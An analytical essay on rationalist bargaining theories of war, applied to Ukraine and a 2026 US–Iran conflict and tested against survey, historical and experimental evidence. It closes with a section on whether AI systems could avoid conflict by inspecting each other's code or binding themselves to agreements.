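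Glavred's *Трамп спешит с миром до января, Путин требует Донбасс* reports that the Trump administration has told European and Ukrainian officials it expects a deal by early January, although Trump denies setting a deadline. Ukrainian officials fear that the hurry will help Russia, which is under less pressure to agree. There was still no settlement at the start of December, and another round of talks was expected that month.

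*Why Ukraine Shouldn't Negotiate with Putin* applies all three standard explanations to the war in Ukraine: poor information, an indivisible prize and commitment problems. A theory that offers this many explanations is hard to refute with a single case. Russian records would count against it, though, if they showed that the Kremlin had expected a long and costly war, had not expected Ukraine to become stronger or better protected, and had still refused a workable compromise.

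### Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began joint strikes on military, government and infrastructure targets in Iran, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and others. Trump and his advisers said a main aim was to ensure that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons, according to international inspectors cited in AP's *US and Iranian negotiators reach tentative deal to extend ceasefire*. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a broader fear that Iran would soon be able to use its missiles and allied militias to attack under the protection of a near-nuclear capability. Iranian officials have said for years that they do not seek a nuclear weapon.

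*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) explains why being close to building a nuclear bomb is both useful and dangerous for a state. Adversaries may hold back for fear that an attack would make the state build one quickly, or they may attack before it can.

The two sides bargained until shortly before the war. American air strikes had badly damaged three Iranian nuclear sites during a twelve-day war in June 2025, and talks that continued into early 2026 did not resolve the dispute over enrichment. *The US–Iran Confrontation* (2026), a blog post from 25 February, mentions a third round of indirect talks that Oman had arranged in Geneva for later that week. Meanwhile, the United States was assembling its largest force in the region for more than two decades. *The U.S. and Iran Can Still Avoid a War* suggested that the buildup might be a way to win concessions and warned that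 bargaining by bluff was unstable with so many weapons involved. A large deployment costs money and so looks like a costly signal, but a government that had already decided to attack would send the same ships and aircraft.

The final offers would help distinguish the explanations. If Iran was willing to accept strict limits on enrichment and Washington refused because it expected Iran to cheat, the war was preventive. If Iran refused because it thought Trump was bluffing, private information is a better explanation. The stated aim fits a preventive war, but the strikes of 2025 had presumably made the shift in power less imminent.

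Debs and Monteiro had considered such a war in 2013 and concluded that it would not be worth the losses. Important nuclear sites were deep underground or near cities, and a limited strike was very unlikely to end the programme. American and Israeli nuclear forces would also limit what Iran could gain from a bomb. With these estimates, their theory implied that a rational government would not attack. The theory could still explain the attack, since American and Israeli leaders may have expected smaller losses by 2026. But this explanation needs support from estimates made before 28 February, because if the attack itself counts as evidence of what leaders expected, no attack could prove the theory wrong.

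The war has so far fitted the 2013 estimates quite well. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas, and three months of fighting had not settled what would happen to Iran's uranium. Kelanic (2026) argues in *A security dilemma made worse* that Washington misdiagnosed Iran and that the war backfired.

Other analysts study the war as an attempt at compellence. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* finds that the American shift from deterrence to compellence increased the burden on Washington without making Iran comply. Another article in Small Wars Journal, which draws on Schelling, attributes the failure to unclear, changing demands and to escalation so rapid that the attackers used up threats they could have held in reserve. The compellence analysis better explains why force brought few concessions than why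 the war started.

Iran doubts that the United States would keep a deal. Iran International's *Iran government says it stopped enemy at borders* notes that hopeful periods of diplomacy in 2025 and early 2026 both ended in strikes. The Iranian academic Foad Izadi predicted that "the cycle of attack, ceasefire, negotiation and attack will repeat". If Iran gives up its uranium, it loses bargaining power it may need against the next demand, like a state that surrenders a mountain pass.

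In May negotiators tried to work around this distrust by dividing the deal into steps. Under a tentative memorandum, both sides would extend their ceasefire by 60 days. Iran would clear its mines from the strait within 30 days and charge no tolls, while the United States would gradually lift its naval blockade and relax sanctions. Each side would risk only a little at a time, as in Schelling's example of the two donors. But the memorandum left the uranium for later talks, and Trump said he would not be comfortable sending it to Russia or China.

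By late June the two governments had an interim agreement and four working groups to carry it out, according to *Iran, US peace talks advance with progress* (China Daily, 2026). On 8 July Trump declared the ceasefire "over". *Fighting While Talking* (Curlee and Tabatabai, 2026) describes how American forces then alternated strikes with pauses until early August while Qatari and Pakistani mediators kept the talks going. In November the two governments were negotiating quietly again, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026). Trump said new American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress.

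## Do statistics and experiments bear the theory out?

The record of a single war seldom shows what each side would have accepted, so several explanations usually fit. Researchers who compare many crises can ask simpler questions, such as whether leaders who would lose office by backing down get their way more often. But governments weigh the same factors that researchers want to study when they decide which crises to enter, so the crises that happen are not a fair sample of those that could have happened (a selection effect).

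Suppose 50 leaders would lose office if they backed down from a public threat, and another 50 would hardly suffer. Because the first group fears the voters, it makes a threat only when success is almost certain. It makes 20 threats, opponents defy one, and that leader retreats. The second group makes 40 threats, opponents defy 20, and all 20 leaders retreat. A researcher who traced the 21 retreats would find that only one leader lost office, and might wrongly conclude that voters don't mind empty threats.

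Deterrence is even harder to study, because when a threat prevents an attack, there is no crisis for researchers to count. Resolve is also hard to measure. Researchers can count troops and warheads, but they have to guess at each side's resolve from things like how close it is to the disputed territory.

### Asking voters about empty threats

Survey experiments avoid selection because the researcher invents the crisis. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Tomz asked more than 1,000 American adults to judge a president's response to one country invading another. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, he threatened to drive the invaders back by force, then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but 33 percent disapproved of the president who stayed out and 49 percent disapproved of the one who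 made an empty threat. Tomz assigned the versions at random, so the difference of 16 percentage points measures the audience cost. It was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

A 16-point loss of approval for backing down commits a president who cares only about approval to carry out a threat only if going to war would lower approval by less. If war would lower it by 10 points, the president will fight. If war would lower it by 25, the president will back down, and an opponent who knows this can ignore the threat. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured a president's approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

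Tomz's second president also differs from the first in two ways. He threatened war, which some people dislike whatever happens next, and then he broke his word. In 2016 Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated the two effects by adding a president who made the threat and carried it out. They found that doves mainly objected to the threat and hawks to the retreat. A leader with a dovish public may therefore be penalized for threatening war even if he follows through, and only the part of the penalty that comes from retreating can commit him to carrying out the threat.

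If voters dislike inconsistency itself, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* reports an experiment in which the president lost support for breaking such a promise, but less than for abandoning a threat.

Most of this evidence came from the United States. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2025) reviewed 369 experiments on international relations in leading journals and found that nearly 60 percent had used American subjects. They then repeated four well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They asked the same questions in every country at the same time and registered their analysis plan beforehand. The results generally held across countries, and the United States was not unusual. In Brazil,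 for example, the estimated audience-cost effect among 2,004 people was −0.87 points on the survey's scale, about eleven times its standard error (supplement to *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*).

Voters in quite different democracies therefore seem to dislike empty threats. This replication tested the direction of the effect, but not whether it is large enough to change what a leader does.

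### Looking for the same thing in real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that the surveys describe real politics. A survey presents the broken threat directly to people, whereas news coverage might not. They cite an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which the penalty for breaking a threat shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information. Real presidents can often do this. The Reagan administration, for example, dropped a threat against Nicaragua after it realised that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there.

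Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 in which a democracy had threatened an authoritarian state. They deliberately picked cases where the theory should have been easiest to confirm, such as those with a clear ultimatum and a show of force. The best evidence would have been a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for not carrying out a threat to take it, and they found no clear case of this.

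The Suez crisis of 1956 had the clearest ultimatum. Britain and France landed troops in Egypt and then withdrew under American pressure, but Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters did not punish the British government for failing to carry out its threat. American voters did turn against President Carter over the hostages Iran held from 1979 to 1981. But in the few cases with any sign of audience costs, the public had wanted a hard line from the start, so it is difficult to tell anger at a broken threat from anger at a weak policy.

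In 1898 the British government published its uncompromising correspondence with France over Fashoda, a disputed post on the Nile, which appeared to make it harder for Britain to back down. But even before then, the public was furious with France and the cabinet was pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to stand firm. Publishing the letters may have revealed this pressure to the French without adding much to it.

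Leaders also seldom make threats they can't back out of. Eisenhower and Dulles promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", a promise nobody could later prove they had broken. Snyder and Borghard add that authoritarian rulers may not consider whether a president's voters would punish him for retreating.

They count the 1962 war between China and India against the theory because India's public stand did not make China yield. Slantchev uses the same war to show that tying one's hands works too well. They disagree about whether to test the theory's claim that leaders can bind themselves or its claim that doing so helps them in bargaining. Nehru does seem to have bound himself, but this brought him no advantage in the bargaining.

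The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. He examined about a dozen great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war, and found little evidence that audience costs had been decisive in any of them. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that Trachtenberg had ignored nearly two decades of work since Fearon's first model and that many of his cases were unpersuasive. If leaders avoid threats that would tie their hands, they presumably fear the audience costs of backing down. Trachtenberg's cases also exclude crises in which both leaders tied their hands and then fought, which is how Fearon's model produces war.

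The surveys and the histories are compatible, because voters can dislike empty threats while leaders avoid making them, which is roughly what selection would produce. But this pattern gives little support to Fearon's stronger claim that audience costs are crucial to how crises unfold. Kenneth Schultz, who first applied the selection argument to audience costs, thinks they may be most powerful where nobody can observe them. Snyder and Borghard object that a leader who runs no risk of punishment has not tied his hands.

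*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* uses statistics to estimate these unobserved costs indirectly, by working out how large each country's would have to be to explain its behaviour in disputes. It does not assume that democracies have higher audience costs. A free press and rules for removing the head of government both help to determine how large the costs are. A country with higher costs starts more disputes, because it can expect its opponent to back down. Higher costs everywhere would still mean more peace, because a country's higher costs also discourage others from starting disputes with it. The estimates depend on governments behaving as the model assumes, so they show what the theory implies more than they test whether it is right.

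### Do nuclear weapons help a state to get its way?

In Powell's account of brinkmanship, a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war will run a greater risk to win. In 2013 Matthew Kroenig argued that a state with more warheads would suffer less, because it could destroy more of the enemy's weapons before they were launched. He studied 20 crises between nuclear states from 1945 to 2001, and counted a state as winning if it achieved its basic aims. The side with more warheads was more likely to win.

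Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reported that nuclear weapons give a state no visible advantage in compellence, the use of threats to force another state to give something up. They studied more than 200 such threats made between 1918 and 2001. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about a fifth of the time, and threats from other states about a third.

The two studies differ in the cases they cover and in what counts as success. Kroenig includes only confrontations between nuclear states, and a state can win one by defending what it has. Sechser and Fuhrmann include only demands for a change, and most of the targets had no nuclear weapons. An American demand on Iraq could appear in their data but not in Kroenig's. Both results could therefore be true. More warheads may help against another nuclear state in a dispute that matters greatly to both, while a non-nuclear state may reasonably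 doubt that anyone would use nuclear weapons to take something from it.

Kroenig's 52 observations also come from only 20 crises, because each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side, and some crises supply several pairs. The United States had more warheads than the Soviet Union in the early crises, and it often had other advantages too, as it did around Cuba. With so few crises, statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of warheads from the effects of those other advantages.

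His finding is more puzzling because states choose which crises to enter. Both sides know roughly who has more warheads, so the weaker side should enter a crisis only when it cares unusually strongly about the dispute. Its greater resolve should offset its smaller arsenal, so warhead counts should predict very little about who wins. If they do predict the winner, either leaders don't fully account for them beforehand, or researchers are picking up something else that goes with a large arsenal. Sechser and Fuhrmann face a similar difficulty, since a nuclear state may make harder demands because it is strong, and harder demands fail more often.

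### Expected shifts in power

To test the theory of preventive war, researchers need to know what shift in power leaders expected. The shift that later occurred can be badly misleading, because if a declining state attacks and cripples its rival, the rival never grows, and the data show no shift in a case the theory is meant to explain.

Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson addressed this problem in a 2015 study by estimating the shifts in military power that governments could have foreseen, using information available at the time. They found that larger expected shifts made war more likely. Their measure is closer to the theory than a measure of past growth, such as the one Weisiger used in his study of how long wars last. But it is still a researcher's forecast, so it would miss the fears of a government that feared a rival for poor reasons.

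In Debs and Monteiro's model, fear of an attack can also stop a state from arming. Some of the largest shifts in power would then never happen, so the data would show neither the shift nor a war. The statistics could therefore understate how much governments worry about such shifts.

Experimenters can remove these uncertainties in a laboratory because they decide how power will change and tell everyone. Dustin Tingley did this in 2011 with a game in which pairs of people bargained over how to divide money. Their relative strength changed over time, and they could choose a costly fight instead of a deal. He varied the probability that the game would continue for another round.

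In many games, people cooperate more when they expect to meet again. The theory of commitment problems predicts the opposite here, as the earlier example of a rising state shows. There, the declining state, B, can get the whole $100 this year but at most $44 a year afterwards, while fighting now is worth $48 a year. Let w be the probability that the relationship continues for another year, and suppose that the players care about nothing else when they compare the present with the future. B prefers to fight when

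48 > 100(1 − w) + 44w,

which is true when w is above about 0.93. At 0.95, the weight in the earlier example, B attacks. If w is 0.9, fighting is worth $480 and waiting $496, so B waits. A longer future makes the single generous payment less important and the years of weakness more so.

In Tingley's laboratory experiment, players wasted more money on fighting when the game was more likely to continue. This is some of the cleanest evidence for the theory, because the players knew each other's strength and had no history of hatred. But they were dividing small sums under rules that prevented binding promises. The experiment shows that people respond to a commitment problem when they have one, but it doesn't measure how often governments have one.

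### The bombing of North Vietnam

In March 1965 the United States began Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign against North Vietnam that lasted until late 1968. President Lyndon Johnson wanted the North to stop supporting the insurgency in South Vietnam and to negotiate. The bombing began with a limited set of targets and gradually expanded, with pauses in which the North Vietnamese government could respond. This approach resembles Schelling's idea of dividing a threat into small steps and keeping further harm in reserve, and critics have often treated the campaign's failure as a failure of his theory.

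Schelling advised John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official who helped to plan the bombing of North Vietnam. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine presumes that Schelling's ideas shaped what McNaughton expected of the bombing, but says that how far he was involved is unclear. The journalist Fred Kaplan wrote that the two men discussed what bombing could make Hanoi do and could not find a good answer. Schelling's biographer, Robert Dodge, disputes Kaplan's account. Schelling denied that his theories had directly influenced American policy in the Cold War. In 1970 he stopped advising the government in protest at the expansion of the war into Cambodia.

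Johnson's bombing campaign against North Vietnam poorly met the conditions in Schelling's published theory. Both sides must have some room to compromise. The threatened harm must clearly outweigh what the victim would gain by resisting, and the victim must believe that it will come and that it will stop if he complies. He must also know what to do and have enough time to do it. Johnson's government could drop more bombs, but Hanoi was fighting to unite the country, so it had little to gain from a compromise that left the South independent. Compliance with an order to stop helping the insurgents was also hard to verify, because Hanoi could have reduced its support for a few months and then resumed it.

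The bargaining range gives one reason why more pain might not have been enough. Suppose Hanoi valued control of the South at 100, thought it had a 70 percent chance of winning, and expected to suffer losses worth 20 in the war. Fighting was then worth 50 to it. If bombing doubled those losses to 40, fighting would still be worth 30. Hanoi would then have accepted a less favorable compromise than before, but Washington was not offering one worth close to 30, and Hanoi would still have rejected a demand to give up the South altogether, which would have left it with nothing.

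Schelling later explained the failure differently, saying that the Americans had wanted to show the Viet Cong, the insurgents in the South, that they could tolerate more pain, "but they weren't rational". This seems too hasty, because a government that cares enormously about the result and expects its enemy to tire first can rationally endure a great deal of bombing. The remark also damages the theory, since almost any failed threat would fit the theory if the theorist could call the victim irrational afterwards.

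The political scientist Robert Pape compared Rolling Thunder with the American bombing of 1972, after which Hanoi signed a peace agreement. He argued that the outcomes differed because the North had changed how it fought. Guerrillas in the 1960s needed few supplies from outside, so bombing could do little to stop them. By 1972 the North had launched a conventional offensive whose tanks and supply lines were exposed to air attack. In his view, bombing works when it spoils the enemy's plan for winning, and punishing the population rarely achieves anything. If he is right, Rolling Thunder's failure is evidence against a central idea in Schelling's theory, the power to hurt, and not only against the way Washington used it. But the United States was also asking for less in 1972, because the agreement allowed northern troops to remain in the South, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of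 the bombing.

### Is war in the error term?

The political scientist Erik Gartzke thinks better data would not solve the main problem. In a statistical model, the error term is the variation that the measured causes don't explain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the outbreak of war belongs there. Governments adjust their offers to everything they can see, so whether the other side accepts depends only on what they can't see. Gartzke compares a government to an archer who allows for the usual wind but still can't say exactly where the next arrow will land. Stock prices are hard to predict for a similar reason, since they already reflect what investors know.

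Gartzke illustrates this with Fearon's example of two sides bargaining over $100. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, war would cost A $20, and only B knows what war would cost B. Gartzke says A's best demand is the one that an average opponent would just accept, so B is equally likely to fight or agree.

But this is not generally A's best demand. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. An opponent with the average cost of $25 would accept a demand of $75, but half of A's possible opponents would fight, so A expects $52.50. If A demands $65, only 30 percent would fight, and A expects $54.50. The lower demand is better because fighting costs A money too.

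| War's cost to A | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $75 | 50% |
| $20 | $65 | 30% |
| $40 | $55 | 10% |

The coin toss occurs only when war costs A nothing. Otherwise, a researcher who can measure A's costs can predict how often crises will lead to war, even though nobody can tell which ones will. Similarly, an insurer can tell which groups of drivers will have more accidents, but not which drivers will crash. Gartzke accepts that theories can identify pairs of states that are very unlikely to fight, and that better signals make war less common. His argument is strong against a historian who claims to have found what made one crisis different from another, but much weaker against statistics about the frequency of war.

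The argument is also weaker for commitment problems, so Gartzke tries to show that such problems matter little. If B's growing power frightens A into attacking, and the attack badly weakens B, then A becomes the side that can't promise restraint. He asks why the fighting would stop before one side could not continue. On this reasoning, preventive wars should be so destructive that governments would avoid nearly all of them, or the rising state could pay its rival in advance.

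Payment in advance may not be enough, as the example of the rising state shows. A war can also end a commitment problem without ruining the loser, for instance by destroying a weapons programme that would take decades to rebuild. Gartzke expected such wars to be long and bitter, which agrees with what Weisiger later found about wars that followed large shifts in power. They may well also be rare, but long and intense wars cause most battle deaths, so a theory of war can't ignore them.

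## What if leaders are biased or escape the costs of war?

In most of these models, a government judges its chances as well as the evidence allows and counts everything a war would cost the country. Fearon set aside leaders who don't, either because they make mistakes or because other people bear the costs. He thought scholars had to work out exactly what the rationalist explanation was before they could test it against its rivals.

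### Leaders who gain from war

Leaders who escape some of the costs of war will accept fewer deals, but there is still a deal both sides would accept. In the $100 example, war costs each side $20 and each demands at least $30. Suppose each leader feels only a quarter of the $20 cost, because other people do the fighting and pay the taxes. Fighting is then worth $45 to each leader, and both would accept any split that gives each side between $45 and $55. Even leaders who felt none of the cost would accept an even split.

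A leader who escapes the costs of war can still make war more likely. In the earlier example, where A makes one demand and only B knows its own cost of fighting, war would cost A a tenth of the territory. A demanded 0.65 of the territory and ran a 37.5 percent risk of war. If A's leader felt none of that cost, he would demand 0.70, and the risk would rise to 50 percent.

Private gains from war can eliminate the range of settlements that both leaders would accept. Suppose each leader bears the full $20 cost but also gets something worth $25 that only war brings, such as military glory or emergency powers. Each now demands $55, and no split of $100 satisfies both. In general, no settlement exists when the leaders' private gains from war add up to more than its costs. If only one leader has such a gain, he demands $55 and the other demands $30, so they can still settle on terms that favour the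 first leader's country.

In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Jackson and Morelli model such leaders. They define a leader's political bias as his share of what the country would win in a war, divided by his share of what it puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war the way the whole country would. A leader whose share of the gains is three times his share of what is at risk has a bias of 3.

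In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War destroys 10 in each country, and the winner takes 40 from the loser, so fighting costs each country 10 on average. A leader with bias B values the war at 20B − 30, which is positive when B is above 1.5. If both leaders have a bias of 1, meaning they are unbiased, neither wants to fight. If one has a bias of 3, war is worth 30 to him, but so is a payment of 10, because he also keeps a triple share of that. An unbiased opponent would be barely willing to pay 10, since war would cost his country the same amount. If both leaders have a bias of 3, both want war, and no payment from one to the other can satisfy both.

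Jackson and Morelli consider only payments of a fixed size. If the two biased leaders could instead toss a coin for the 40, each would value the toss at 40 and the war at 30. Powell's coin toss would then again be better than fighting, provided that the loser paid. The toss appeals to these leaders because their bias works like a taste for gambling. But it can't supply glory or emergency powers, so gains that only war brings are a more serious obstacle to a peaceful settlement.

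Citizens may want a biased leader even though he might take them into a war they would rather avoid. In the example, the country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from its unbiased neighbour. This is Schelling's advice to bargain through an agent whose motives differ from one's own. It is dangerous because citizens have to choose the leader before they know what disputes he will face. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the winner of a war could take 40 and a 10 percent chance that it could take 60. Against an unbiased neighbour, a leader with a bias of 2 would collect 5 in the first case and 10 in the second, or 5.5 on average. A leader with a bias of 3 would collect 10 in the first case. In the second he would demand almost 17, the neighbour would refuse, and the war would cost his country 10. He would still bring in 8 on average, so the citizens would choose him despite the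 10 percent chance of war.

### Regimes and the evidence

In this model, two unbiased leaders never fight if they can make payments and enforce a deal. Jackson and Morelli offer this as a new explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders are usually less biased than dictators. It would also explain why democracies tend to win their wars against autocracies, because a biased leader will go to war at worse odds. A weak state may start a war it expects to lose if its leader would keep enough of the winnings.

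In the model, peace depends on leaders' bias rather than on democracy itself. An elected leader may expect a war to help him win the next election or to benefit companies run by his friends. He may instead have a bias below 1 if he would lose office after a defeat. Focusing on bias makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because researchers can classify governments much more easily than they can measure a leader's bias. Scholars had noticed the peace between democracies long before 2007, and others explain it by shared norms or by checks on executive power.

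There is better evidence that politicians respond to their own share of the costs. In *No Kin In The Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023) compared how members of the United States Congress with draft-age sons and those with daughters of the same age voted on conscription during the two world wars and the wars in Korea and Vietnam. An earlier version of the paper used data on 3,693 legislators and 9,210 of their children. Having a draft-age son made a legislator 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, and support recovered once the son was too old to be drafted.

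The comparison is convincing because parents do not choose their children's sex, and because the effect disappears when the son is no longer in danger. But the votes were on conscription, not on whether to go to war, and a legislator could support a war while wanting other people's sons to fight it. The study also doesn't show which group of legislators weighed the costs more as the whole country would. Evidence about private gains is weaker, since Weisiger found no support for Goemans's claim that leaders gamble on victory to save themselves.

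In *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, the economist Christopher Blattman argues that Putin, as a personal autocrat, did not have to weigh the interests of his soldiers and citizens before invading Ukraine. But in *Why We Fight*, published by the Next Big Idea Club, Blattman also points out that Putin spent 20 years trying to control Ukraine by less costly means, including propaganda, bribery, assassination and support for separatists. This fits the theory, because a ruler who escapes most of the costs of war still has some reason to prefer a deal. Putin's lack of accountability therefore does not by itself explain why he stopped looking for one.

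### Honour, justice and sacred places

Ordinary people may also value fighting for reasons unrelated to the prize. According to a New York Journal of Books review of *Why We Fight*, Blattman's examples include peasants in El Salvador who fought landlords because they resented their treatment, without hoping for more land. If each side in the $100 example valued revenge at $25, they could not settle, as with the two glory-seeking leaders. If each valued it at only $10, each would demand $40, and they could still settle.

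Honour can also make both sides value a compromise less. Suppose each side values sole control of a holy site at 100 but any shared arrangement at only 20. War is worth 30 to each, so both prefer it to sharing. As Baliga and Sjöström note, war is then "Pareto optimal", meaning that no available alternative would make one side better off without hurting the other. They leave such cases out of their survey and think compromises exist in many disputes. In 238 BC, for instance, Carthage avoided a war with Rome by giving up Sardinia and paying 1,200 talents.

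Payments of this kind may fail when the dispute is about rank. Kirshner (2023) argues in *Classical Realism in World Politics* that most great powers are not usually in danger of destruction and compete for status and respect as well as material gains. A state that pays its rival to keep the peace may seem to be submitting, and the loss of status could matter more to it than the money.

It is hard to tell when a value really rules out compromise. Schelling observed that a demand is easier to defend when it rests on a principle, so a leader who would accept half a province has good reason to call all of it sacred. A refusal to compromise would be better evidence than the leader's word if it left the leader much worse off and gained him nothing in later bargaining.

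### How overconfident are officials?

Fearon's other group consists of leaders who make mistakes. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending advanced courses at four institutions, including the US National War College. Each participant estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some others were about future events. The participants made 63,130 judgements in total.

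Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, and they were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they were completely certain. Friedman calculated that 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer. About two thirds scored worse than they would have by answering "50 percent" to everything.

They also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever statement they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more. The two probabilities should add up to about 100 percent, but across 280 such questions, the average answers added up to 110 percent. Friedman suggests that this habit may contribute to mutual optimism, in which both sides in a war overrate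 their chances.

A bias of that size would rarely be enough to prevent a settlement. If two governments' estimates of victory add up to 110 percent, a war over $100 is worth $110 to them together, less its costs. With costs of $20 each, the total is $70, well below the $100 they could divide by agreement. A deal would be impossible only if war cost each side less than $5. But 110 percent is an average, and some pairs of governments will be much further apart. If each is 75 percent sure of winning, each demands $55, and together they demand more than the $100 available.

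Friedman also gave some officials, chosen at random, a short explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, which they spent an average of two minutes reading. Their Brier score, the average squared error of their estimates, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not seen the explanation. Lower scores are better, and answering "50 percent" every time gives 0.250, so even the officials who read it remained overconfident. The improvement counts against the assumption, made by some theorists, that officials judge uncertainty well because they have strong reasons to. Officials who had already done all they could to improve their judgement would have gained little from two minutes of reading.

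These were quick answers to a survey, whereas governments make real decisions in groups, with more time and information. Groups may correct individual errors or make them worse. When David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, they found that the analysts were underconfident. Friedman thinks the analysts' organisation may have overcorrected for their natural overconfidence. In experimental war games, overconfident players were more likely to attack without provocation. But the survey cannot show how often overconfidence has caused a war.

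### When the same facts lead to different forecasts

Two governments can also disagree without either being careless. Since 2000 Kirshner has criticised Fearon's claim that lasting disagreement between rational people must come from private information. He argues that thoughtful, dispassionate experts often reach very different conclusions from the same evidence because they have different theories of how the world works.

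For example, suppose two general staffs have identical and complete figures on both armies. A's officers believe that tanks decide modern wars and give A a 75 percent chance of winning. B's officers believe that fortifications do, and give B a 75 percent chance. With war costing each side $20, both expect to gain $55 by fighting, and no split of the $100 can give them both that much. In the earlier example of two armies of unknown quality, the sides stopped disagreeing once they honestly shared their estimates. That would not help here, because both sides already have the same facts and each thinks the other's theory is wrong.

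Kirshner traces the mistake to economics. In the theory of rational expectations, everyone in the economy uses the same, essentially correct model of how it works. As the economist Thomas Sargent put it, "All agents inside the model, the econometrician, and God share the same model." Kirshner replies that this requires known odds, like the one-in-nine chance of rolling a total of five with two dice, and that nobody knows the odds in international politics. He also argues that largely misguided worries about financial stability slowed British rearmament in the 1930s. A government with the same reports on Germany but different ideas about finance might have spent more.

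Fearon treats this kind of disagreement as a failure of full rationality, and he uses the rational model as a benchmark for identifying what else must be true for war to occur. Debs and Monteiro defended their account of the Iraq War in a similar way, saying that no useful theory can explain everything about a war.

The benchmark shows that disagreement alone does not rule out a settlement. In the example, the two estimates must add up to more than 140 percent before a settlement becomes impossible. But the benchmark can't show that private information caused a particular war when the two sides may simply have held different theories. Fearon could not find a clear case of leaders losing confidence because an enemy was stubborn. This fits Kirshner's view better than Fearon's own, since a government that thinks its enemy has the wrong theory has no reason to learn from the enemy's confidence.

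Kirshner goes too far in claiming that the whole approach fails if rival theories persist. A commitment problem can cause war between governments with identical forecasts. A government can also agree with its enemy about who would win a war but misjudge how much that enemy would suffer. His criticism is strongest against the attempt to explain rival forecasts of victory entirely by secrets. It may also apply to shifts in power, because a state that expects its power to fall steeply will want compensation that its rival sees no reason to give.

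### Rivals or additions?

In *Up with international relations theory, down with the -isms* (2022), Blattman recommends combining game theory with psychology instead of choosing between schools of thought. His book *Why We Fight* gives five causes of war, which 80,000 Hours summarised for its podcast interview with him. Two of them, uncertainty and commitment problems, are Fearon's two explanations. The other three are unchecked interests, as when leaders bear few of the costs; intangible incentives, such as revenge; and misperceptions.

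The causes can combine to rule out a deal. In a version of the $100 example, suppose each leader feels only half of the $20 cost, would gain prestige worth $5 from fighting, and overrates his chance of winning by 6 percentage points. Ignoring half the cost would raise each leader's demand from $30 to $40, prestige alone would raise it to $35, and optimism alone to $36. Any one of these would leave room for a deal, but together they raise each demand to $51, so the two demands total more than the $100 available.

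In this example, bargaining theory can account for the causes that Fearon left out. Private gains and honour change what a side would get from war or from a compromise, and overconfidence changes what it expects to get. The same calculation then shows whether there is a settlement both sides would accept. Even a leader who cannot estimate the odds of winning a war has to decide which offers to refuse, though Kirshner would expect those decisions to be hard to predict.

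Blattman's summary for the Next Big Idea Club describes most of the causes as ways that a society or its leaders come to ignore the costs of fighting. This description does not fit commitment problems well. In the example of the rising state, B knew that war would destroy a fifth of everything but attacked because it expected to lose more by waiting.

Misperception and private information are still competing explanations of a particular war, because they imply different remedies. If Russia underrated Japan in 1904 because Japan had hidden its strength, a trustworthy observer could have corrected the mistake by reporting Japan's actual strength. But if Russian leaders underrated Japan because they despised its army, they would probably have dismissed the report.

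## Would AI systems that bargain with one another avoid conflict?

In 1904 Russia had no reliable way to inspect Japan's army. Advanced AI systems might find it much easier to inspect each other, because they are computer programs, and one could in principle read another's code, or run a copy and see how it behaves. A system might also commit itself by changing its own code. If so, private information and commitment problems would both become less serious, and capable AI systems might nearly always find a settlement inside the bargaining range.

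*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) introduces a series of essays on this subject. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In that series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* tests the hopeful argument against each cause of war between rational parties.

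### Inspection and binding promises

Private information would matter less if each AI could copy itself and let the other inspect the copies until it was satisfied. Commitment problems would matter less if two AIs could build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. For example, the rising state's rival would have no reason to attack if the rising state could bind itself to an even split. Both sides could likewise bind themselves to accept the result of Powell's weighted coin toss before it took place.

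Clifton doubts that AIs could always use these methods. Building a more transparent successor might take so long that an AI fell dangerously behind its rivals. AIs might also become able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect one another or redesign themselves. Some systems may be too complex to check, if the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run computationally demanding simulations of them.

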